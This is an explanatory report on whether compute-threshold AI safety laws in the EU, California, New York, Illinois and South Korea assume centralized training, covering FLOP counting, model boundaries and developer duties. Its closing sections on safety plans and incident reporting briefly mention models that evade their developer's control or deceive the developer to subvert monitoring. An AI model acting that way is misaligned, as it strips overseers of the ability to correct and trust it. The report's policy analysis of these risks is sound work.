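# Could frontier AI safety rules entrench centralized training?

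## Centralized training and the rules written around it

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, including the large language models behind today's chatbots and coding agents. A small number of companies train them. Since 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea have written safety rules for these models, mainly out of concern that a very capable one could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on its own or escape its developer's control. Lawmakers needed to identify such models early, and they chose similar tests based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Once that number passes a fixed threshold, the rules place duties on the company that trained the model.

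The test suits the way large companies work now, with one company training one model on chips it controls. Capable models can also be developed by many owners pooling their computers over the internet, or by a small firm building on a model that someone else has trained and published. It is an open question whether the rules fit these methods, and whether they could keep AI development centralized even after the technical reasons for centralization have weakened.

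### How a company trains a frontier model

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge and varied body of data, mostly text, through the model. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. This gives the model a broad command of language and facts, but it is not yet much use as an assistant. In post-training, the developer turns it into one through fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards successful attempts.

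A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens this total to the distance a car has traveled. People often confuse training compute with the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second. The article says post-training uses far less compute than pre-training. That was fair for the models it covers, but reinforcement learning has since taken up a larger share of training compute.

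No single chip could finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, so companies divide the work among thousands of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). One common method is data parallelism. A company loads a copy of the model onto each of several groups of chips and gives each group its own share of the data. Each group calculates how its copy's parameters should change. The system then combines the results into one change and applies it to every copy, so the next round starts from identical models. Chips do no useful work while they wait for results from other chips, so companies have traditionally put them all in one building and connected them with very fast, specialized networks. Such a building needs a great deal of electricity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power draw of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts,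 roughly the supply of 80,000 households, and cites projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030.

In centralized training, one company usually owns or rents the chips, holds the finished weights and decides who may use them. This is convenient for governments because there are few such companies and large data centers are hard to hide.

### One site or several, one party or many

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by how many sites house the chips and how many parties contribute them. Their example of a run with one site and one party is xAI's model Grok 3. This is centralized training, in which one organization trains a model on tightly connected chips that it controls, usually at one site.

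With more sites but still one party, the run becomes distributed training, which takes place across several distant sites under one coordinating organization. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in this way, and Google its Gemini 1.5. The main attraction is electricity, because few places can supply a single site as large as the biggest runs call for. (Engineers used to call any run on more than one chip "distributed", which today would cover every frontier model.)

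Training across many sites is called decentralized when many independent owners contribute the computers and there is little or no central control. One example is INTELLECT-1, a model of about 10 billion parameters that the startup Prime Intellect trained on GPUs on different continents over ordinary internet connections. Newer algorithms make this possible by letting the copies of the model exchange results far less often.

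INTELLECT-1 fits that corner a little awkwardly. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for training "without a central coordinating entity", but a company organized this run, and they concede that no training protocol had become fully decentralized as of mid-2025. The looser wording, "little or no central control", covers the cases that exist. It also allows for runs that have an organizer, which matters for the law because a duty could fall on that organizer.

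The paper's diagram shows only a question mark in the last corner, where many parties have their chips in one place. A computing center that several universities share comes close to this arrangement. New York's frontier AI law, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, exempts one such center by name, the Empire AI consortium of research institutions in the state.

For a rule that attaches to a company, the number of independent contributors to a training run matters much more than the number of data centers. A company that spreads a run over four data centers is still one company with one set of weights, so it is clear who must file the report. Once a second independent contributor joins, people can start to argue about who the developer is.

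### The rules in December 2026

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or presumption applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* bases its case for thresholds partly on the finding that a model's errors fall predictably as its training compute grows. Abilities tend to grow too, though less smoothly. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because runs that large cost millions of dollars. The article recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look, partly because better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of performance. According to research it cites, algorithmic progress has the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months.

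The first threshold to take effect was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The order also covered computing clusters, which it defined as single data centers with very fast internal networks and a capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second, as the lawyer Harned explained in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. In the provision on models that might aid malicious cyber activity, the 10²⁶ threshold applied only to training in such a cluster. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, used the same figures for clusters but did not require a single data center. Harned also cites a rough estimate from that time by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that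 training a model would cost about $7–10 million with 10²⁵ operations and $70–100 million with 10²⁶.

Five laws carry the main compute thresholds today.

| Law | Compute threshold | Who carries the duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²³ FLOP as a sign of a general-purpose model; 10²⁵ FLOP for a presumption of "systemic risk" | Provider | Duties began on 2 August 2025; the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026 |
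| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developer, with further duties for large ones | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and outside audits from 1 January 2028 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two further criteria | Developer that trained the system | In force since 22 January 2026; the ministry is generally deferring fines for at least a year |

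The two European figures differ in legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the lower one comes from non-binding guidelines. It corresponds to the compute that developers typically use to train a model with one billion parameters, and a model above it may still fall outside the rules if it lacks generality. The higher figure is in the Act itself, but only as a presumption. The provider, meaning whoever develops a model or has it developed and places it on the market under its own name, may argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission may also designate a model that falls below the higher figure, and it can change the figure.

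The American states set a firmer threshold. California's SB 53, which the legislative archive AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenues above $500 million in the preceding year. New York's law and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat these definitions nearly word for word. New York adopted them on 27 March 2026, when its governor signed an amendment replacing a version signed in December 2025, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the firm Davis Wright Tremaine sees a common state-level model emerging. If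 the shared definitions fit some way of building models badly, all three states will have the same problem.

California's wording could change, though. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The drafters also knew that they were leaving out smaller companies. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that it wished to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and that models from such companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation.

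South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to a government decree. According to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, a system that meets the threshold falls under the Act's safety duties only if it is also state of the art and could have widespread, significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. In September 2025, while the ministry was drafting the decree, Asia Business Daily reported that no model in South Korea or abroad yet met the threshold, but that report is now more than a year old. The July 2026 amendments deal with other matters. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), listed the main points of the 2026 draft decree as public procurement, subsidies, venture funding and research institutes, and did not list the threshold.

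### Three claims in one

The charge that such rules entrench centralized training runs together three claims, and they need different kinds of evidence.

One claim is that the rules assume centralized training. Careful reading of the legal texts can settle most of it. None of the five thresholds depends on a single data center, which is where Executive Order 14110 made this assumption. If the current rules make it too, it would have to be in how their definitions link one person, one model and one quantity of compute. Even there, New York and Illinois left some room for decentralized training, because their definition of "person" includes any "group of persons acting in concert". It is less clear whether a thousand strangers who lend their GPUs to a project are acting in concert.

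Another claim is that the rules fit other methods badly, including distributed and decentralized training and several ways of building on finished models. One of these is fine-tuning an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Model merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one, with little or no further training. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. A rule can fit badly in two ways. It may miss a model as dangerous as those it covers because nobody's training compute passed the threshold, or it may apply to someone who cannot comply, for instance because other people hold the weights. The claim can be tested by applying the rules to specific cases.

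The strongest claim is that the rules change which methods developers choose. Its extreme form is regulatory lock-in, in which a rule keeps one technology dominant by making the alternatives more expensive or illegal, even after the reasons for the rule have weakened. The usual proposed remedy is a technology-neutral rule, which specifies the required result and leaves the technical means open. Establishing the claim requires evidence of what developers would have done without the rule, which can't be found in the statutes. A rule written with one arrangement in mind can also encourage a different one. For example, developers who wanted to avoid the single-data-center clause in Executive Order 14110 had a reason to split their chips between two data centers.

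A safety law can assume centralized training, and fit the alternative badly, without changing which one a developer chooses. Suppose a developer can train a model in its own data center for $150 million, or train an equally good one on a pool of contributors' computers for $200 million. The pool costs more because slow connections waste much of the chips' time. A safety law written with a single company in mind adds $2 million to the cost of using the data center and $10 million to the cost of using the pool, where contributors must first set up a legal body to sign the filings. The developer chooses the data center, which costs $152 million compared with $210 million for the pool. It would make the same choice without the law, when the costs would be $150 million and $200 million.

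Let *C* be the cost of centralized training and *D* the cost of the alternative for an equally good model, and let *r* and *s* be what the rule adds to each, counting delay and legal risk as money. The rule turns a developer away from the alternative only if the alternative is cheaper without the rule (*D* < *C*) and more expensive with it (*D* + *s* > *C* + *r*). A rule that fits the alternative badly makes *s* larger than *r*, but this doesn't affect the developer's choice if the alternative is already more expensive.

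The condition can start to hold without a change in the law. If better algorithms cut the pool's cost to $145 million, it would be $5 million cheaper than the data center before the cost of the rule. But the rule would still add $8 million more to the pool's cost than to the data center's, bringing the totals to $155 million for the pool and $152 million for the data center. The developer would therefore keep training centrally, now because of the law.

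## How training compute is counted

Whether any of the five safety laws applies to a developer, and so can add to its costs, depends largely on its model's training compute. Regulators are concerned with what a model can do, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rule out a precise list of abilities because these models have so many uses. The guidelines use compute instead because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data in a single figure that a developer can estimate fairly easily.

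Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, explains why test scores would be a worse basis for thresholds than training compute. Tests go out of date quickly, and a developer could lower a model's score on one without making the model much less capable. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold, however, usually produces a weaker model. Compute also tracks spending, so a threshold is a rough test of a developer's budget, though a looser one each year as chips get cheaper.

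Heim adds that outsiders could check the figure. A cloud company that rents out chips can see how much compute a customer uses without seeing the customer's data or model design. This works best when one company supplies all the chips for a training run. If the chips belong to hundreds of owners, each owner sees only a small part of the run.

### Two ways to estimate the total

In an annex to the guidelines, the European Commission describes two methods. The architecture-based method multiplies the number of passes that the training data makes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For many language models this simplifies to

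*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

where *C* is training compute, *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. The 6 comes from the way training works. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more operations.

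Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model released in 2024 with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI lists the same figure. This total is almost four times the European threshold for systemic risk and well under half the American one.

DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture-of-experts model, so only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active on any given token. Kili Technology, a data company, puts its training data at 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the active parameters, a third of the European threshold, but 6.0 × 10²⁵ with all of them, six times the threshold. Using all the parameters is an easy mistake because the Commission defines *P* as the total number of parameters. However, it offers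 the formula only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter works on every token. For other models, a developer has to count the operations in each pass, which leads to the lower figure.

Whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold can depend on how its training compute is counted. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek trained the larger version of its model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, and 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active. Counting only the active parameters gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below the European threshold. Counting every parameter would give 3.2 × 10²⁶, above both the European and American thresholds. The lower estimate covers only pre-training and leaves out the computation that relates the tokens in an input to one another, which grows with the length of the input. DeepSeek did a good deal of further training after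 pre-training, so the full total could easily exceed 10²⁵.

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* is how long they ran in seconds, *H* is their top speed in operations per second, and *U* is the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission gives the example of a language model with one billion parameters, trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. It takes the top speed as 989 trillion operations per second, assumes the chips achieved half of it, and arrives at about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. That assumption is the weak point, because if the chips had achieved only 35 percent, the total would have been about 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Outsiders can often find out how many chips a company has, but rarely what share of their top speed the chips achieved.

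Providers may use either method or another, as long as they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30 percent. That margin around the V4-Pro estimate runs from 6.8 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵, so an honest developer could report a figure on either side of the threshold.

### What goes into the total

When lawmakers began to write thresholds, developers had no agreed standard for what to count as training compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out test runs and everything after pre-training.

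For the 10²⁵ threshold, the European Commission expects providers, as a general rule, to count all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the compute used to generate some synthetic data and to train any existing weights that the developer builds in. For the lower figure of 10²³, providers count only the operations that directly contribute to changes in the parameters.

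California also counts training compute cumulatively. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. But the statute's definition gives no formula or margin of error, so a developer close to 10²⁶ has less guidance than one close to the European threshold.

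The Commission also lists what providers may leave out, such as safety testing, the training of separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning, and research whose only product is knowledge. The research exclusion is large. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The counted total can fall while a company's overall use of compute grows. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but GPT-5 probably took more once experiments are included.

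Leaving out the compute used for research makes the count workable, because nobody could match every experiment to a particular model. As a result, a newcomer who copies a known training method can have the same total as the company that spent billions developing it. A compute threshold therefore covers large training runs directly, but it only indirectly covers the large research budgets that set the leading companies apart.

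### What counts as one model

Counting a model's cumulative training compute requires deciding where one model ends and the next begins. This is difficult because companies update their models constantly and, as the European Commission acknowledges, techniques such as distillation and merging make a model hard to delineate. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the "large pre-training run", which builds the model's general capabilities from a large amount of data. Smaller experimental runs before that point fall outside the lifecycle. Anything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has others do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, even after release.

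Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and releases it. It adds 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations of reinforcement learning in the spring and another 10²⁴ in the autumn, releasing the updated model each time. Under the Commission's reading, these are all the same model, so its total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ in the autumn and passes the 10²⁵ threshold. The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, and from then on continuously assess and reduce the model's systemic risks. If each release were counted separately, none would reach the threshold.

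If someone else does the later training, the Commission treats it as a modification. Whoever makes the modification generally becomes a provider only if it used more than a third as much compute as the original training. California's vetoed SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold, under which fine-tuning with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have produced a separate covered model.

The same training steps can count as part of an existing model or as a modification of it, depending on who performs them. This is the clearest sign that the European method assumes centralized training. The Commission must identify one provider before it can determine what counts as one model. If the members of a consortium take turns at training on behalf of a common provider, their work counts as one model. If they have no common provider, the guidelines leave it unclear whether they have made one model or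 several.

### One run, one set of records

An operation counts the same wherever it runs, whether in a data center in Texas or on a gaming computer in Lisbon. The hardware-based method allows for mixed and changing equipment, because a provider can average the speeds of different chips and add up the periods in which different numbers of them ran. With the architecture-based method, an organizer needs only the size of the model and the number of tokens processed, which whoever hands out the work would normally record. It doesn't need to know anything about the contributors' chips.

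Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission once it knows that a model will reach the threshold, which may be before training is complete. The drafters justified this on the grounds that training takes "considerable planning" and an "upfront allocation of compute resources". The European Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins. A company that has booked 50,000 chips for three months can make that estimate. The organizer of an open pool can set a target number of tokens, but can't be sure how many people will join or how long they will stay.

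Records are a bigger problem when training passes from one group to another. Each group knows how much compute it used, but the last one needs everyone's figures to work out the total, and developers often don't publish them. DeepSeek's (2026) model card for V4 gives the number of active parameters and a license that lets anyone modify the weights, but no token count or compute total. A small firm building on V4-Pro can find the token count in the technical report and make the rough calculation above, but it would struggle to account for DeepSeek's later training to within 30 percent.

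A pool's model may also cross a threshold that an equally good model trained in a data center stays under. If the data center model takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and the pool needs 20 percent more because slow connections make each operation less productive, the pool's total is 1.08 × 10²⁵, and the European presumption applies only to its model. This matters only for models close to a threshold, and only if pools are less efficient. In those cases, a neutral count can add to the cost of decentralized training but not centralized training.

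Governments also depend on whoever holds the records to report honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the European, American and British approaches all rely on self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them or of discovering undisclosed runs. Heim's outside check is still only a possibility. Estimates from public information can be rough. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores, and in trials on models with known totals its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations could therefore easily look like one trained with half or twice as many. A regulator can ask a single company for its logs, but if a thousand contributors had trained the model, it might find that no one had kept them.

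### How well compute tracks risk

Even a perfect count would be of little use if compute no longer indicated what a model can do. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) argued that frontier AI laws depend on progress coming from pre-training ever larger models on ever more data. That approach suited regulators because it needed scarce chips and a lot of electricity, its results were fairly predictable, and only a few large companies could afford it. Caputo thought it might be ending, since leading models were using about 15 trillion tokens, out of a world stock that one estimate put at around 300 trillion, and several companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large runs. The gains were coming instead from "reasoning" models, which are trained through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length and use more compute each time they answer.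 If this continued, Caputo expected more companies to reach the frontier in more varied ways, and compute thresholds to miss many of them.

The prediction about pre-training has only partly held up. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. But DeepSeek more than doubled its training data between V3 and V4, and Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

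Reinforcement learning has been easier for the law to cover than inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. Caputo doubted that the AI Act's phrase about cumulative compute could cover reasoning models, but a few months later the Commission adopted a count that includes any computing that changes the parameters, and California explicitly named reinforcement learning. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the existing thresholds and found none that attaches a duty to inference. It suggests that an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in a model that answers straight away might take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but even a tenfold reduction would take a model from the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations down to the European one of 10²⁵.

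*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. But inference compute isn't a fixed property of a model, because whoever runs the model decides how long it works on a problem, and with an open-weight model that could be anyone. A developer therefore could not report the combined figure before training, and being able to report it that early was one of the main reasons for choosing compute as a measure. The same paper notes that reinforcement learning needs fewer exchanges of parameter updates between machines than pre-training does, which makes it better suited to decentralized training. Reinforcement learning is growing in importance, and it is also easier to spread among many owners.

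Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at a given scale. DeepSeek's models support her argument. The smaller version of V4 has 13 billion active parameters and was trained on 32 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Yet *DeepSeek-V4* reports that in the company's tests, the smaller V4's base model beat that of V3.2, an improved V3, on most measures of knowledge, though it did worse on some coding and mathematics tests. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) included V4 in its May list of seven frontier models. On its pre-training compute alone, V4-Pro would not fall under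 the European presumption, while the much weaker GPT-4 of 2023, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would.

Heim accepts much of this and, like *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, defends the threshold only as a filter that triggers a closer look. The filter is meant to let a government see what is coming and act if a model proves dangerous, while other laws can deal with how people use AI. Heim developed the argument further in a later paper with Leonie Koessler.

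This defense is good when the threshold catches a harmless model, because the closer look can correct the mistake. It is weaker when the threshold misses a dangerous model, since nobody then looks closer. How well it works depends on whether officials can review models below the threshold and update the threshold when it goes out of date.

### How many models exceed the thresholds, and who can change them

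In a list that runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more, and 22 others that it could not rule out having reached that level. It does not count variants of the same model separately. Far fewer models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The list gives estimates of 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok-3 and, more speculatively, 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

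Today's numbers are certainly higher, but companies now publish too little about training for outsiders to give exact figures. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Sexton still wrote of "only a handful" in May 2026, but relied on Epoch AI's figures from the year before. A fixed threshold meant for a few exceptional models will cover many more within a few years.

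The European Commission has the widest powers to respond. It can change the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, and can add other indicators such as test results. It can also designate models below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. A provider that contests the presumption has to compare its model with the most advanced ones. Since that standard rises as the best models improve, an older model may be able to leave the category without any change to the threshold. The provider can't base its argument on safeguards it has added to the model, and it must meet its obligations while the Commission considers the argument.

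Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the 10²⁵ threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its powers to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so.

American officials have less discretion. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but legislators removed that power to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The Department of Technology can recommend changes each year, but only the legislature can make them. Sexton notes that California and New York also lack an explicit power to designate a model based on its abilities. In those states, the threshold decides who is covered rather than only triggering a closer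 look. South Korea's threshold is in a decree, which the government can amend without a new act of parliament.

An outdated threshold burdens small developers more than large ones. The largest companies passed 10²⁵ FLOP years ago and already have staff to handle the paperwork. As computing gets cheaper, the developers who newly cross the threshold will more often be small firms, universities and eventually pools of contributors. These groups have the least experience with compliance, and pools may not have a legal entity to handle it.

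## Who must register, report and publish safety plans

When a model passes a compute threshold, someone has to notify officials, write a safety plan and answer for any failure to do either. The EU AI Act places these duties on whoever puts the model on the market, while the American state laws place them on whoever trained it. A company that trains and sells its own model fills both roles, but in other arrangements the roles may be split.

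### The legal definitions

The AI Act defines a provider as any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops a model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name. The phrase "other body" could cover a provider that is not a company. Releasing the model "free of charge" doesn't exempt the provider from the duties, and the European Commission treats uploading a model to a public download site as placing it on the market. But the model must also be supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", so volunteers with no business interest in their model could try to argue that their activity isn't commercial.

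Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that commissions a model from another company and releases it is the provider, even though it did not train the model. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out use of its model there, and another company builds the model into a European product anyway, that company has the provider's duties.

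The American state laws attach duties to training. Under SB 53, in the copy that AGORA reproduces, a person who has only "initiated the training of" a frontier model is already a frontier developer if that person "intends to use" more than 10²⁶ operations. The final texts of all three state laws include the words about initiating training and the revenue threshold of $500 million. The Illinois law omits the words about intention, so it is a little less clear there whether a developer is covered from the first day of a run or only once the total passes 10²⁶.

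The revenue threshold that makes a frontier developer "large" applies to the developer "together with its affiliates". An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. A rich company therefore can't stay below the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But a startup that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has little revenue is not "large", however much it spends on training.

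The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in 2025, had a different test from the final law. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). Suppose volunteers train such a model on their own chips, which would have cost $150 million to rent, and earn nothing from it. Lawyers could have argued under that bill about whether the volunteers had spent anything. Under the final law, the only doubt is whether the members' other income counts, because the group has no revenue from the model.

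The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those above the revenue limit. They can be fined for failing to publish a document or report an incident. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation in California, while in New York and Illinois it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, but none of the three statutes sets a fine for them if they fail to publish or report.

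### Notification and registration

Under the AI Act's two-week notification rule, a provider must give the Commission an estimate of the model's training compute to two significant figures and explain its method. A provider whose first estimate falls below the 10²⁵ threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's development. If a provider fails to notify the Commission when required, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider. To comply, a provider needs someone to plan the run and keep a running total of its compute, but it doesn't need to own a data center.

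Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it before they release a model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. A group in Canada or India that publishes a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would therefore need someone with authority to appoint a representative on its behalf.

The Commission can now enforce these duties. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A group with no turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million. Europe's systemic-risk duties have no revenue limit like the American one, so a small developer above the threshold faces much greater legal risk in Europe than in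 the United States.

New York requires large frontier developers to register. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The statement gives the company's names, its main business address, the address of every office in the state and three contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has done so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes. State officials publish a list of registrants and can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

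The state office that runs the scheme opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require nearly the same statement from 1 January 2027, but with yearly renewal. SB 53 does not require registration.

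Almost every item on New York's form is written for a company. An informal pool of contributors has no shareholders to list and perhaps no business address, and it may be unclear who owns the model. This is mostly a theoretical problem for now, since a pool would have to register only if it counted as large. The duty to file clearly falls only on large frontier developers, but the penalty clause is worded a little more loosely. It applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and the law doesn't define that term. Read literally, the clause might cover a small firm that only runs someone else's model.

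New York's law also covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, so a single contributor in Brooklyn might be enough to bring a worldwide training run under the law.

### Safety plans and model reports

A frontier AI framework is a company's published plan for managing catastrophic risk. The state laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

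Only large frontier developers have to write a safety plan. It covers ten topics, including how the company decides which abilities would be dangerous, how it uses outside testers and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The company must follow its plan, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the plans required by California and New York as identical, although New York adds that the description must be "in detail".

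The states leave most of a safety plan's content to the company, so a large developer could in principle write one for decentralized training, but someone would need the authority to carry it out. A review before release is possible only if someone in the project decides when to release the model. The duties on internal use are harder to apply to decentralized training. Large developers must send state officials a summary of any risk assessment of internal use, normally every three months, because a model the company has never released could still harm the company or others. When the developer is an open pool, it is hard to tell internal use from external use.

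Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A volunteer project could write one in an afternoon. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments.

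Under the state laws, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A shared project that sends its unfinished weights to contributors for training has therefore probably not deployed the model, so its transparency report is not yet due.

The EU requires more detailed records. According to the European Commission, providers must document the model's design, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption for the authorities, and give companies that build on the model the information they need. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model has systemic risk, they must assess and reduce the risks and test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare the technical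 documents unless the model has systemic risk.

The energy figure is a small requirement that is much easier for a centralized developer to meet. Energy consumption, unlike training compute, depends on the chips used, so a pool's organizer would have to collect figures from contributors or estimate it.

### Incident reports

The American laws require all frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" involving one of their frontier models. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, all three laws also require the developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

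The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers loss of control over a model, and unauthorized access to its weights or their theft or modification, if any of these causes death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

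A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for incidents, but the developer of an open-weight model may learn of one from the news. The reporting deadlines allow for this because they depend on what the developer knows. The deception part of the incident definition suits open-weight models less well because it covers only deception of the developer. It wouldn't apply if a dangerous model deceived a hospital running its own downloaded copy. The hospital could have the best evidence of the danger, but it would have no duty to report it unless it was also a frontier developer.

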